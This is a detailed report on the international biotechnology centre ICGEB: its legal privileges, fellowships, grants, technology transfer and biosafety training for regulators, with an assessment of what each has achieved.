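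The Board controls admission, so it could still decide by simple majority to ask every new applicant to ratify the Convention first, without amending the treaty. It has less freedom with existing members. The treaty is difficult to amend, and Article 14 gives members and other developing countries access to the intellectual property from the centre's research. The article also forbids the Board to set criteria for that access that are "prejudicial to any Member or group of Members". A rule that withheld a patented technique from one distrusted member would be hard to reconcile with that.

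### Publication, premises and customs

Article 14 also requires the centre to publish all its research results, unless publication would conflict with its intellectual property policy. This requirement clearly reflects the experts' fear in 1981 of "secrecy and monopoly", since a centre that kept its results to itself would have recreated the problem it was meant to solve. But there is no exception for results that would be dangerous to publish, and the intellectual property exception would not keep them secret, because a patent is itself a public document.

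In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave out of their papers the methods they had used to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board later relented, and both papers appeared in full. On a literal reading of Article 14, ICGEB could not have agreed to such a request even if its own Council had supported it. ICGEB's own Board controls the work programme and could have kept the experiment out of it, but only if somebody had seen the danger in advance, and dangerous results sometimes come as a surprise.

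The centre's premises are inviolable, meaning the authorities may not search them or seize anything inside. Under Italy's 2021 agreement, L'Indipendente reported, no Italian official may enter the Trieste site on official duty without the Director's consent, and then only on conditions the Director approves. The newspaper called the centre a kind of state within a state and concluded that Italy had given up any possibility of supervising a laboratory that does genetic engineering.

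This conclusion goes too far, but there is a real problem behind it. Such privileges are standard for international organisations, and they stop a host from using its police or courts to pressure a body that belongs to many countries. The wording in the Statutes follows the 1946 convention on the privileges of the United Nations almost word for word. However, that convention was written mainly for offices, not for laboratories that store viruses. Under the BWC, Italy must prevent the development of biological weapons anywhere on its territory, including in the Trieste laboratory, yet it needs permission to enter and inspect it.

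Staff have narrower protection than the building, since their immunity covers only what they say and do in their official capacity. It should not protect a researcher who steals a sample. The 1946 convention also requires an official's immunity to be waived where it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests. The centre itself can't be sued unless it agrees. Perhaps partly to make up for this, the Financial Regulations require the Director-General to insure it against claims for injury or damage caused by gross negligence or reckless acts.

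Goods that the centre imports or exports for its official use are exempt from customs duties and from "prohibitions and restrictions". This exemption is useful to a laboratory, given the Selected Committee's worry about slow imports in New Delhi. But export restrictions include the licences that governments require for dangerous microbes and for equipment such as fermenters. Read literally, the clause would let the centre send a pathogen from Trieste to New Delhi without an Italian export licence. It is less clear that a parcel for a former trainee's laboratory would count as official use. A British or American supplier would still need a licence from its own government, because neither country is a party to the Statutes.

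The main counterweight is paragraph 9 of Article 13, which L'Indipendente did not mention. It requires the centre to cooperate "at all times" with the authorities of the host and other members to help the administration of justice, secure the observance of national laws and prevent abuse of its privileges. The equivalent passage in the 1946 convention refers only to "police regulations", so the duty in the Statutes is broader. Italian safety law therefore still matters inside the centre, although Italian officials need the Director-General's consent to enter and enforce it. A Director-General who refused a reasonable request from safety inspectors would breach the Statutes and come into conflict with the government that pays €10 million a year. The arrangement would probably work well in an ordinary case, but it would be weakest if the Director-General had something to hide.

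One member, Colombia, asked for more than cooperation. When it joined in 1997, it declared that inviolability would not prevent its authorities from setting up "effective control and inspection mechanisms" to check compliance with its laws on biosecurity, health and natural resources. It also declared that the Council's safety regulations could not override Colombian biosafety rules. This has mattered little so far because the centre has no laboratory of its own in Colombia. The call for bids to host the Latin American Component was due to open in June 2026. If Colombia won, its inspectors would expect to have the right to enter the new laboratory.

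## How does it transfer skills and technology, and what has that achieved?

Member countries take on few obligations when they join ICGEB, but their scientists can gain a good deal. The centre trains these scientists in its own laboratories, funds research in their laboratories at home, runs courses and meetings, and passes production methods to companies. It publishes figures for most of this work but much less about what later happened to the trainees and their laboratories, which matters more for judging whether poorer countries gained a lasting ability to do biotechnology.

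### Fellowships

The main fellowships honour Arturo Falaschi, the centre's first Director-General. Applicants may live anywhere but must be nationals of a Member State, according to ICGEB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Nationals of countries that have only signed the Statutes, such as Spain and Thailand, cannot apply.

Under a procedure that ICGEB introduced in July 2026, a Kenyan graduate who wants a doctorate, for example, first sends a short online form naming her preferred laboratory and supervisor. The supervisor invites the most promising candidates to make a full application, with transcripts, proof of English and three academic references. Kenya's Liaison Officer, who represents the country in its dealings with the centre, must then endorse the application before a committee at the centre chooses among the endorsed candidates. The main criteria in ICGEB's *Arturo Falaschi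 PhD Fellowships*, the call for March 2026, were the quality of the project, the candidate's record and the potential benefit to the home country.

The endorsement gives each government a veto over applications from its own nationals. Officials could use it to favour fields that the country needs, or to favour their friends. Governments seem to have less say over short visits, since ICGEB's September 2026 call, *Arturo Falaschi Short-term Postdoctoral Fellowships*, mentions selection by the committee but no endorsement.

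The table gives the 2026 terms. SMART (Scientific Mobility for Advanced Research Training) sends people to laboratories that the centre does not run.

| Fellowship | Where | Length | Monthly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral | Trieste, New Delhi or Cape Town | 3 to 4 years | €1,500, $1,122 or 16,500 rand |
| Postdoctoral | Trieste, New Delhi or Cape Town | 2 years, sometimes 3 | €2,300, $1,749 or 27,500 rand |
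| Short doctoral | Trieste, New Delhi or Cape Town | 1 to 12 months | Same as doctoral |
| Short postdoctoral | Trieste, New Delhi or Cape Town | 1 to 6 months | Same as postdoctoral |
| SMART | A laboratory in another Member State | 3 to 9 months | $1,500 before a doctorate, $2,000 after |

For stays at its own sites, the centre also pays for return travel, health insurance, visas and, for doctoral students, university fees. It offers nothing for partners or children, which probably rules out some parents. Students in New Delhi graduate from Jawaharlal Nehru University and those in Cape Town from the University of Cape Town. Those in Trieste enrol at one of several partners, including Britain's Open University. All of them graduate with a degree that employers recognise, though they may not all return home.

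The 2026 calls do not require fellows to return home. The centre relies on incentives instead. The most successful postdoctoral fellows can apply for a grant to start their own research group, according to ICGEB's *Arturo Falaschi Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The group must be in a Member State, but not necessarily the fellow's own.

From 1988 to 2016, the centre awarded almost 900 doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships to researchers from more than 64 countries, according to ICGEB's *30 years of biotechnology for global development* (2016). That is about 32 a year, more than the 20 or so people a year that the experts of 1981 had planned for the centre to train on site. However, the centre also had many more scientists than they had planned for.

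### From Lagos to Lahore and back

ICGEB launched the SMART fellowships in 2014 to let scientists from developing countries learn from each other. Applicants find a host laboratory in another Member State and submit their own CV, the host's CV, proof of identity and two references. In the programme's first few years, ICGEB evaluated 136 applications and awarded 28 fellowships, or about one in five.

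One of the winners was Temitope Salaam, a researcher at the Federal Institute of Industrial Research in Lagos. She wanted to make biodegradable plastic from sustainable raw materials, using bacteria that store spare carbon as polyhydroxyalkanoates. These natural polyesters can replace ordinary plastic in some products. Her host was Nazia Jamil at the University of the Punjab in Lahore. In 1983, the Selected Committee had turned down Lahore's bid to host the centre.

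Salaam spent six months there. She worked out which growing conditions suited the bacteria, and used PCR, a method of copying chosen stretches of DNA, to study variation in the genes that make the plastic. She also presented her work at an international conference. Back in Lagos, she adapted the methods to her own laboratory and taught them to two colleagues, as she recounts in ICGEB's *My SMART Experience* (2024).

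At today's rates, her stipend would be $12,000, plus travel, insurance and a fee for the host laboratory. For that, an institute in Lagos got three people who could do the work. There are probably few cheaper ways to move a technique between countries. The case also shows how quickly the centre loses control of a skill, since nobody in Trieste had to approve the two colleagues who learned it.

ICGEB presumably chose the six fellows in the booklet because their visits went well, and most of the others describe what they learned or hoped to do, not what they later did. Noelia Boccardo, a doctoral student from Buenos Aires, spent three months in Havana learning to infect plants with pathogens under controlled conditions, a way to test whether engineered crops resist disease. The visit contributed to a published paper. At the time of her account, she was confident she could set up the tests at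 home but had not yet tried.

### Grants for research at home

Since 1988, the Collaborative Research Programme has paid scientists to do research in their own countries. Anyone with a post at a university or research institute in any Member State except Italy may apply. The project must include a real partnership with a laboratory abroad, though not necessarily one of the centre's. In one current project, pharmaceutical engineers at the German International University in Cairo are working with heart researchers in Trieste on nanoparticles to treat heart disease.

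A grant is worth up to €25,000 a year for up to three years. According to ICGEB's *CRP Guidelines 2025* (2025), it can pay for laboratory supplies, basic equipment, training visits of up to three months, conference travel and publication costs. It can't pay for machines costing more than €10,000, the lead scientist's salary, building work, repairs or overheads. The institute keeps the equipment afterwards. These rules suit laboratories that already have power, freezers and a paid lead scientist, but do little for countries that have no such laboratory.

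The centre funds research projects in yearly instalments. It releases the next instalment only after approving a progress report and confirming that the laboratory has spent at least 80% of the last one. A research group can't apply again until the centre has judged its previous project satisfactory.

Until 2026, the programme had an odd rule about students. A laboratory in Kenya could use the grant to pay a stipend to a long-term trainee from Ethiopia, but not to a Kenyan. The aim was presumably to encourage exchange, but it meant that a programme for building national capacity could not support the students most likely to stay. In May 2026, the Board agreed to let laboratories spend up to 30% of a grant on local students and postdoctoral researchers, according to WindPress. For the largest grant, that comes to:

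€75,000 × 0.30 = €22,500 over three years, or €625 a month

That is less than half what the centre pays a doctoral student in Trieste, but in many member countries it would be enough to keep a student in the laboratory.

Demand far exceeds supply, with a record 847 applications for 2026. National governments do much of the screening, because each Liaison Officer may endorse only three standard applications and two from young scientists who have recently returned home, according to ICGEB. Excluding Italy, 68 countries could endorse at most 340 applications. Unless the total includes applications under special schemes, at least 507 of the 847, or about 60%, could not have reached the centre's reviewers. A committee discards the weaker of the endorsed applications, and independent experts assess the rest before a second decision at the centre.

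The centre probably awards only 20 to 30 new grants a year. It had 65 projects running in 35 countries in 2023, according to ICGEB slides from that year, and each project lasts up to three years. At that rate, the success rate for 2026 would be around 3%. By 2016, the programme had funded about 450 projects for almost €19 million, or roughly €42,000 each.

Donors have added schemes for particular countries. Italy's development agency pays for grants of up to €24,000 a year for two years in Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya and Uganda, according to ICGEB. Aid money can therefore reach scientists whom the ordinary programme leaves out, such as those in Uganda, which is not yet a full member.

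### Courses for scientists and vaccine makers

Courses reach far more people than fellowships but give each of them much less. A typical course has 25 to 50 participants and five to ten instructors. Workshops in member countries draw 80 to 120 people, and the larger meetings at the centre's own sites draw 250 to 300. Between 1988 and 2016, the centre held more than 500 events, with over 23,000 participants. Someone who attends a meeting may gain a useful contact or idea, but not every participant can be counted as trained in the way the 900 fellows were. Some events have a narrower purpose, such as teaching regulators to assess GMOs or scientists to guard against misuse.

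The training of African vaccine makers in November 2026 was close to the practical end of this range. The centre ran it with the Developing Countries Vaccine Manufacturers Network, an association of producers, as the eighth course in the series. ICGEB reported that the ten participants came from countries including Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The five weeks online and the practical week with filgrastim could give them a better grasp of how to plan a transfer, check its risks and test the product, but the course did not provide a vaccine process or a licence to make a vaccine.

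The week-long course in Trieste is for people who already work in the field, and would be too short to turn a beginner into a production engineer. One participant, Randa Hamed Ali, came from the Egyptian Drug Authority. Including regulatory staff makes sense because a factory cannot sell a vaccine that its national regulator cannot assess.

The course is also more open than the fellowships. Ghana is not yet a member of the centre, and neither is Sierra Leone, which had a participant in the previous course. That course ended in April 2026 and also took ten people, from Bangladesh, China, India, Senegal, Sierra Leone and South Africa, according to ICGEB's *Technology Transfer Training Strengthens Global Biomanufacturing Capacity*. An earlier group of ten included people from Argentina, Nicaragua, Thailand and Vietnam, according to Area Science Park, where the centre has its headquarters. If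 all eight courses were about this size, the series has trained about 80 people. It is much too early to say whether the latest ten will help an African plant produce a vaccine.

### How a company learns to make a medicine

The Biotechnology Development Unit in Trieste, which hosts the vaccine course, has spent more than 25 years working out how to make biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines whose patents have expired. A competent chemist can usually work out how to make the molecule in an ordinary pill. A protein from living cells is much harder to copy, because small changes in how the cells grow or how staff purify the product can alter it. A company that gains the right to make such a medicine when the patent expires therefore still needs to learn how to make it.

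The unit's products include insulin, human growth hormone, interferons and erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Filgrastim, one of the simpler products, is a good example of what a transfer has to include.

A company that wants to make filgrastim needs a vial of frozen bacteria that carry the human gene. It grows these into a large frozen stock, so that every batch starts from the same cells. It also needs a written protocol covering what to feed the bacteria, when to switch the gene on and how to recover the protein. Recovery is delicate because filgrastim tends to form clumps inside the bacteria, which staff must dissolve so that the protein can fold into its proper shape. Finally, the company needs tests to check that each batch is pure and active.

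Written instructions are rarely enough for work like this, so the unit trains the company's staff. By 2021, more than 100 scientists had learned in the centre's laboratories how to produce biosimilars and control their quality, according to slides from ICGEB (2021). The unit also offers video training as an alternative to a stay in Trieste, with modules that cover production from the cell to the purified protein, according to ICGEB's *Video based training*.

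When its staff return, the company still has to scale up the process, because the unit works only up to pilot scale, a step below industrial production (ICGEB, 2024). Larger tanks mix and cool differently, so engineers have to adjust the process and then show the regulator that the medicine still matches the original. A company that manages this can apply the same general methods of growing bacteria and purifying proteins to other products, such as interferon alfa, which the unit also makes in bacteria.

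By 2016, the centre had transferred processes or licensed patents to partners in sixteen countries, among them Argentina, China, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, Syria and the United States. ICGEB's account of that year does not name the companies or give the fees or conditions. The missing terms matter because an exclusive licence could give one local firm a monopoly, which would undercut the aim of cheaper medicine. They also matter for security, because a contract that did not restrict onward sharing would let the firm pass the cells to anyone, although for filgrastim the danger would be slight.

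Money does not seem to be the main motive. The centre reported in 2016 that agreements with biotechnology companies had recently earned it about €4.5 million, compared with about €93 million in research grants won between 2003 and 2015.

The New Delhi laboratory has concentrated on low-cost diagnostic kits. By 2016, more than 20 kits, for diseases such as HIV, hepatitis and dengue, were on sale in 40 developing countries. In *I am sure ICGEB will do better under DBT* (Koul, 2014), the site's outgoing head said its dengue kit had 90% of the market, but did not say which market. The kits benefit patients but add less to those countries' scientific capacity, because a clinic can use a test without anyone nearby knowing how to make it.

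### Did national capacity grow?

Between the opening of its Cape Town laboratory in 2007 and May 2026, the centre awarded 350 fellowships and 110 research grants to African scientists. The pace seems to have picked up, as *Building Science Capacity in Africa* reports 120 doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships and 30 grants in the first ten years. That publication is an overview of Trieste's scientific institutions by The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), which is one of them. The two fellowship totals may not be comparable, since the later one could include more short visits.

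The 350 fellowships over 19 years average less than one per year for each of today's 24 African members. Even if every fellow returned home and did well, that would be too few to transform a country's science on their own. They could still make a large difference to one institute, as Salaam's visit did on a small scale.

Also, not everyone who wins a fellowship completes the training. COMSTECH, the science committee of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, reported that four of the 14 fellowship winners in its joint programme with the centre gave up their places. Those who do finish may stay abroad, or go home to find no post and no money for enzymes. For capacity to grow, a good share of them have to find work where they can use their skills and teach others. ICGEB does not appear to have published the share of fellows who return home.

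There also seems to be no public external evaluation of the centre as a whole. Salam's nearby physics centre, also largely funded by Italy, was evaluated in 2024, according to ICTP (2024). ICGEB has plenty of material for such a study, because it has to assess each research grant before the same group can apply again, but it mostly publicises the successes. A committee gives two prizes a year to the grants that best combine good research, training and cooperation between countries, according to ICGEB (2024). The prizes may encourage good work, but they don't show how well the average grant performs.

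The same problem affects what former fellows say. In June 2025, the centre recorded 30-second testimonials at an alumni meeting in Trieste and published them as *Many voices, one global journey*. People who travel to a reunion are more likely than others to have thriving careers and fond memories. Pew Charitable Trusts (2014), an American foundation, used a better method to assess its fellowship scheme for Latin American scientists. It counted how many scientists its former fellows had trained, and compared the fellows who had returned to Latin America with those who had stayed in the United States. A similar count of the centre's former fellows would show whether Salaam's experience was typical.

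Publications are another common measure. Researchers at the three sites had produced more than 2,700 by 2016, some in leading journals. That is good evidence that trainees learn from active scientists, the Selected Committee's main concern in 1983. But most of these publications came from the centre's own laboratories. Papers that former fellows published from Nairobi or Dhaka five years after leaving would be much more informative.

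Even a high return rate would not show what would have happened without the centre. Its committees choose people with strong records, some of whom would otherwise have won a place in London or Boston. India and China now have large biotechnology industries, but their own governments spent far more on them than the centre could. The centre's contribution should be easiest to detect in small countries with few other options. A study comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would be a fair test of its effect.

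The best available evidence probably comes from the drug manufacturers, because a company that sells an approved medicine has clearly learned to make it. ICGEB reported in both 2016 and 2021 that most of the companies that received its processes were using them to produce biosimilars. This self-reported claim would be more convincing with a list of companies and products. Several of the countries involved, including Argentina, Cuba and India, already had capable biotechnology firms. The centre told its governors in May 2026 that it had industrial projects in Ethiopia and Kenya. A working plant in either country would be stronger evidence that it can build capacity from a low base.

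On this evidence, the centre has trained many individuals well and helped some firms make medicines that they might otherwise have had to import. This plausibly raised the capacity of whole countries, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

### Do the host countries gain most?

One criticism is that most members pay for laboratories in other countries. Engineering News' *International genetic engineering and biotechnology body holds top level meeting in SA*, a report on the 2023 Board meeting, noted that the centre had almost 70 members but concentrated its research in three of them. People in those countries have the easiest access to the equipment, seminars and jobs. The imbalance is greatest in New Delhi, which had about 400 of the centre's 650 researchers in 2016. Most of the staff there are Indian.

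Lawrence Banks, the Director-General, told the governors at the same meeting that the centre's 726 personnel came from 53 countries. He reported that the share of foreigners was growing in both New Delhi and Trieste, and that Cape Town had "a really nice balance". Later figures only partly support him. ICGEB says 67 researchers from 22 countries trained or began training in New Delhi between 2023 and 2026, which is a respectable range of countries but only about 20 people a year at a very large site.

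The centre's funding arrangements make some of this hard to avoid. Italy used to provide most of the Indian laboratory's funding, the laboratory's outgoing head told Koul, but in 2012 Italy announced that each host could pay for its own site from 2014. India was then contributing around 100 million rupees (somewhat under $2 million), and its biotechnology department was preparing to take over. A government that pays for a laboratory will want its own students in it, and ICGEB's *Fellowships* lists a separate doctoral programme for Indian nationals at the New Delhi site. South Africa similarly supports universities that apartheid disadvantaged. In 2024, a programme with its science department gave them seven research grants (ICGEB, 2024) and nine short fellowships (second notice, ICGEB, 2024). These are good causes, but they add to capacity in a host country.

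The centre applies different rules to money from its core budget. Laboratories in Italy can't apply for the research grants, and India may endorse no more applications than Burundi. Postdoctoral fellows can't normally take up a place in their own country, and SMART fellows can go to Italy, India or South Africa only in exceptional cases, according to ICGEB's *Arturo Falaschi SMART Fellowships*. These rules appear to work, at least in Africa, where only two of the 72 fellowships funded from the core budget between 2007 and 2016 went to South Africans.

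The 72 were also unevenly distributed. Nigeria received 21 and Egypt 11, while seven of the 19 African countries that were members by the end of the period received none. Some of those seven had joined late, and others may have had few graduates who could compete. An equal right to apply helps countries with good universities most, so the members with the least biotechnology may find it hardest to use the centre.

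## How did it teach the safe use of genetically modified organisms?

ICGEB trains scientists to make GMOs, and since 1991 it has also taught the officials and scientific advisers who decide whether a company or institute may plant them in their countries. By that year, biologists had been writing safety rules for genetic engineering for more than fifteen years, and UN agencies were finishing a code of conduct for countries that had no rules of their own.

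### From Asilomar to a United Nations code

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, showed how to insert DNA from other sources into the DNA of a monkey virus, according to ICGEB's *The Future of Biotech Governance*. He and other biologists worried about the possible consequences, and in 1974 they asked colleagues to postpone some experiments. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They agreed that laboratories should match their precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed restricted rooms and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

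Britain and the United States issued guidelines for this research in 1976, and Japan followed in 1979, according to UNIDO's *Safety Guidelines and Procedures for Bioscience-Based Industry and Other Applied Microbiology* (1986). The United States loosened its rules as laboratories gained experience without the accidents people had feared.

Many people praised the Asilomar conference as responsible self-regulation, but some felt that it excluded the public, according to the Global Young Academy, an association of early-career researchers. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, complained the same year that the participants had not explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications, according to Inf'OGM, a French publication on GMOs. Nobody from the global South took part. The precautions were meant for laboratories, so they were little help to an agriculture ministry that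 had to decide whether to allow modified cotton to be grown in a field.

UNIDO and the World Health Organization (WHO) had been in contact about laboratory safety since 1982. In 1985 they formed an informal working group with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), according to UNIDO (1986). The Food and Agriculture Organization joined about four years later. ICGEB was one reason to act quickly. Its scientists were about to start work, and the countries that had offered to host the centre or its affiliates had rules ranging from "almost no control" to something like the American or British guidelines. Governments had chosen the sites without asking about safety, and less than two years later UNIDO's staff regarded uniform rules for the whole network as urgent.

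A UNIDO consultant suggested that ICGEB should train people to handle GMOs safely and help poorer countries adapt guidelines to their needs. UNIDO's staff thought the centre might eventually take over the group's work and monitor national safety laws. Arturo Falaschi, the centre's director, was less keen, although he came from the same Stanford department as Berg. According to UNIDO (1990), he told the group in December 1989 that research was the priority and the centre's five-year budget had no money for developing guidelines. The group acknowledged that few of those present had direct experience in developing countries, and that guidelines would have little value without adequate monitoring.

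The agencies responded with UNIDO's *Voluntary Code of Conduct for the Release of Organisms into the Environment* (1991), completed that July. Under the code, each government was to name an authority to handle applications and have competent scientists independent of the applicant assess the risks. It was also to tell local people before a release, check that applicants kept to the safety conditions and monitored the site, and report any unexpected harm to international organisations.

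Researchers were to assess the risks at each stage from laboratory to market, keep records, and notify the authority or get its approval before a release. They were also to disclose any refusals in other countries. Where a country had no authority, the researcher was to inform the nearest equivalent ministry and suggest how it could find independent scientists to assess the risks. A company that wanted to plant a crop might therefore help a government find the crop's assessors, which shows how few resources some governments had.

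Nobody could enforce the code, which created no inspectors or penalties. It did not call for changes to existing national rules, and countries could choose whether to invite outsiders to review how they applied it. Its best hope of influence was that funding organisations would require researchers to comply. The code was still useful as a model, because a ministry with no rules could copy its list of duties into a regulation. It also proposed an international advisory service, and UNIDO later ran one online under the name BINAS.

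### Courses, a research station and a database

Despite Falaschi's reservations, the centre began its own safety courses in 1991. According to Tepfer and Ripandelli, who both worked for the centre, about 900 scientists from more than 80 countries had attended by 2005, or roughly 60 a year (*Activities of the ICGEB in the Area of GMO Biosafety Capacity Building*, 2005). Participants included officials who ruled on applications and scientists who made GMOs.

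The early workshops taught general principles. In 2005 the centre added a more practical one, at which 36 scientists from 17 countries examined the kind of data that applicants submit. This made sense because regulators spend much of their time looking for weak points in applicants' dossiers. *ICGEB GMO Biosafety Workshops* (2007), a notice from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, announced a similar 11-day workshop for May 2008.

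The centre set up a Biosafety Unit in 1997. At the end of 2004, it opened a research outstation at Ca' Tron, in the countryside north of Venice, with support from a local foundation. Two groups there studied viruses and bacteria that attack plants. They planned to create disease-resistant crops, using what they learned about the risks to make them safer from the start. Researchers from developing countries could then follow their example or do part of their own work at the station.

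Staff also built two databases. One held more than 5,000 scientific articles on possible risks from releasing GMOs. The other, the Risk Assessment Searching Mechanism, was an index of the assessments behind official decisions. In 2005 it had 475 records from 18 authorities, covering 122 "events" in 14 plant species. An event is one particular insertion of DNA into a plant, from which breeders derive a whole line, so two maize lines with the same gene in different places count as two events. On average, there were almost four records for each:

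475 ÷ 122 ≈ 3.9

Some authorities may have assessed the same event more than once, for different uses. An official in Ghana reviewing an application for one of these plants could still probably see which questions several other governments had asked. The official could not simply copy their answers, because pests, wild plants and farming methods differ between countries.

### How a risk assessment works

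The main international rules for such decisions are now in the Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in 2000 and which took effect in 2003. An importing country can require a risk assessment before the first shipment of a living GMO intended for release there, and it can refuse the shipment. An annex lists the steps of the assessment.

Weedy rice is a good test case, and Tepfer and Ripandelli proposed it as a topic for an expert seminar. Also called red rice, it is closely related to cultivated rice. It grows in and around rice fields and competes with the crop. Suppose a company wants to sell rice with a bacterial gene that protects it from stem borers, caterpillars that tunnel through the plant.

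1. The assessors identify new characteristics that could do harm. Weedy rice might acquire the gene by crossing with the crop and become a worse weed. Ordinary rice crosses with weeds too, so the assessors consider only the difference that the new gene makes.
2. They estimate how likely the harm is. This depends on how often the plants cross, whether the offspring survive, and whether stem borers were keeping the weed in check.
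3. They evaluate the consequences, such as smaller harvests, more weedkiller, or the loss of wild rice nearby.
4. They combine likelihood and consequences into an estimate of the overall risk.
5. They recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. They might suggest that farmers rotate their crops, or that nobody plant the rice near wild populations.
6. Where they are uncertain, they can ask for more data, recommend precautions or have somebody monitor the crop after release.

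The Protocol cautions assessors against treating a lack of knowledge as evidence of either danger or safety. The government then decides, and may also consider some social and economic effects. Assessors often describe risk in words such as "low" or "moderate" because good numbers are scarce. UNEP had warned the working group in 1986 that the risks of released organisms would be difficult to measure, partly for lack of data on long-term effects.

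Likelihood is the hardest part of the weedy rice case, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a field has room for 10,000 mature weedy plants, each of which produces 200 seeds, or 2 million in all. Rice mostly pollinates itself, so assume that only one weed seed in a thousand comes from crop pollen. That gives 2,000 hybrid seeds. If they survive as well as the others, 10 of the next year's 10,000 weeds will carry the gene.

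Now suppose that carriers suffer less from stem borers and produce 300 seeds instead of 200. For simplicity, assume also that all their offspring inherit the gene and that no more crosses with the crop occur. The ratio of carriers to other weeds then grows by half each year, so after *n* years it is:

(10 ÷ 9,990) × 1.5ⁿ

| Years later | Weeds with the gene | Seeds produced | Mature weeds |
|---|---|---|---|
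| 0 | 0.1% | 2.0 million | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.05 million | 10,000 |
| 17 | 50% | 2.5 million | 10,000 |
| 30 | 99% | 3.0 million | 10,000 |

The gene has spread throughout the weed population, and the field produces 50% more weed seed, but the farmer has the same number of weeds as before. Space and light limit how many can grow, so the extra seedlings die from crowding.

The result is very different where stem borers limit the weed. Along a muddy ditch with plenty of empty ground, 1,000 weeds might each leave an average of 0.9 successors, so after five years about 590 would remain. If every plant had the gene and left 50% more successors, the average would be 1.35, and the ditch would have almost 4,500 weeds after the same period. Ecologists call it ecological release when a population grows because something that had limited it no longer does.

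Researchers can measure fairly well whether a gene makes a plant fitter, for example by growing plants with and without it side by side and counting the seeds. Tepfer and Ripandelli pointed out that it is much less clear how to predict whether a fitter weed will become more abundant, which is what matters most to the farmer. An assessor who assumes that any gain in fitness is harmful would reject some safe crops, but one who tests only in crowded fields could miss a weed that would spread in less crowded places, such as a ditch.

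The type of gene also matters. A gene for surviving weedkiller gives a weed no advantage until somebody sprays, and then it may determine which plants survive. American weedy rice has acquired this kind of resistance from Clearfield rice. Breeders produced Clearfield rice by inducing mutations, not by genetic engineering, so the Cartagena Protocol does not cover it. The 1991 code had a better principle for such cases, which was that regulators should focus on the characteristics of the product and not on the technique that produced it.

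### Regulators in Africa and the Caribbean

Most biosafety training in the 2000s was brief. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Education and Training in Biosafety* (2007) reported that about 60% of the regular courses in a worldwide list were short and that only two master's degrees were devoted to biosafety. A 2006 evaluation found that most recent training was in workshops of about a week, often introductory, and called for longer courses.

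In June 2008 ICGEB announced that it had received a $3 million grant to support regulatory systems for biotechnology in Africa, according to the Gates Foundation's *ICGEB Recieves Grant to Strengthen and Expand Biosafety Systems in Subsaharan Africa* (2008). UNEP, the European Commission, Italy's environment ministry and the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity have also supported the centre's work with regulators.

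Between 2012 and 2020, at least 896 regulators and scientists attended the centre's forums, 574 of them from Africa and 322 from the Caribbean, according to *Regulatory Development, Synergies and Training for Biotechnologies in the Global South*, an entry that ICGEB itself submitted to the UN database South-South Galaxy. The forums lasted only three to five days. For longer training, the programme sent 28 regulators on exchanges with offices in Argentina, Australia, Canada and Uganda, and awarded 15 fellowships for master's degrees with British and Australian universities. Another 274 African regulators were using online courses that their own authorities could run. The exchanges and degrees came closest to what the 2006 evaluation had asked for, and they reached 43 people, about one for every 21 who attended a forum.

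This work extended beyond the centre's member states. Wendy Craig's *An Introduction to ICGEB* reports that the centre's safety specialists were active in 31 countries from 2012 to 2018, including Caribbean states that had not joined. Craig, who led the group, was also one of three experts who presented at a risk assessment workshop under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2019).

### Did the training change laws or decisions?

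The best evidence comes from the Caribbean, where an independent consultant evaluated a project in which ICGEB did much of the teaching. The University of the West Indies ran the project from 2011, with a budget of $12.9 million, to give 12 countries working biosafety systems. The project achieved very little in its first three years, according to *Terminal Evaluation of the UN Environment Project* (Risoli, 2019). A 2014 review estimated that it would deliver only about a quarter of what had been promised. The university then brought in ICGEB, which worked under four contracts between 2015 and 2018.

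The project recovered. The Caribbean Community, the regional bloc, approved a common biosafety policy in 2017, and the project drafted a model law. ICGEB deserves some of the credit, but a new management team had also started at about the same time.

Results were weaker at the national level, where decisions are made. All 12 countries made progress in drafting, revising or adopting rules, but only a few had produced a national policy or law. None had a fully working system when Risoli visited in early 2019. The countries gave their own systems an average score of 14 out of 32, and only four reached 16. They thought they had become much better at informing the public but saw little improvement in regulation and administration.

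Risoli gave several reasons why extensive training had changed little. The workshops were short, and many people attended only one or a few. Those who learned to assess GMOs went back to offices that received hardly any applications. One person told Risoli that the workshops had covered a lot of "fundamentals" but that "the problem is their applicability". Only St Lucia had completed a full practice assessment, on maize and soya for food and animal feed. Risoli also worried that the region would still depend on foreign trainers once the money ran out. ICGEB had raised some of these concerns itself and recommended a larger role for regional bodies.

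A biosafety law also needs support from ministers and members of parliament, which training civil servants does not secure. Outcomes differed among the African countries where the centre worked. Nigeria passed a biosafety law in 2015 and approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019. Uganda's regulators were experienced enough to host visiting colleagues, but the president twice declined to sign a biosafety bill that parliament had passed. Tanzania's agriculture ministry stopped field trials of GMOs in 2018. Julius Mugwagwa, who studied technology regulation in Africa, told the journalist Nordling that most countries there "still do not have meaningful policy processes".

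There seems to be no public evaluation of the African programme like the one for the Caribbean, and the figures in ICGEB's own account measure participation. Approvals would be a poor measure of success, because a well-trained regulator should sometimes reject an application. It would be more useful to compare the quality of the assessments an office wrote before and after its staff took part.

### From biosafety to regulatory science

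The centre's safety specialists now work as the Regulatory Science Group. Regulatory science is broader than biosafety and covers the methods regulators use to judge whether products are safe, effective and of good quality. At the Cape Town laboratory, for example, a postdoctoral fellow studied the rules that hinder the use of biopesticides in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute, a Californian research centre where she later worked. The teaching has also broadened. In October 2026, ICGEB and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit organised a course in New Delhi that combined biosafety with biosecurity.

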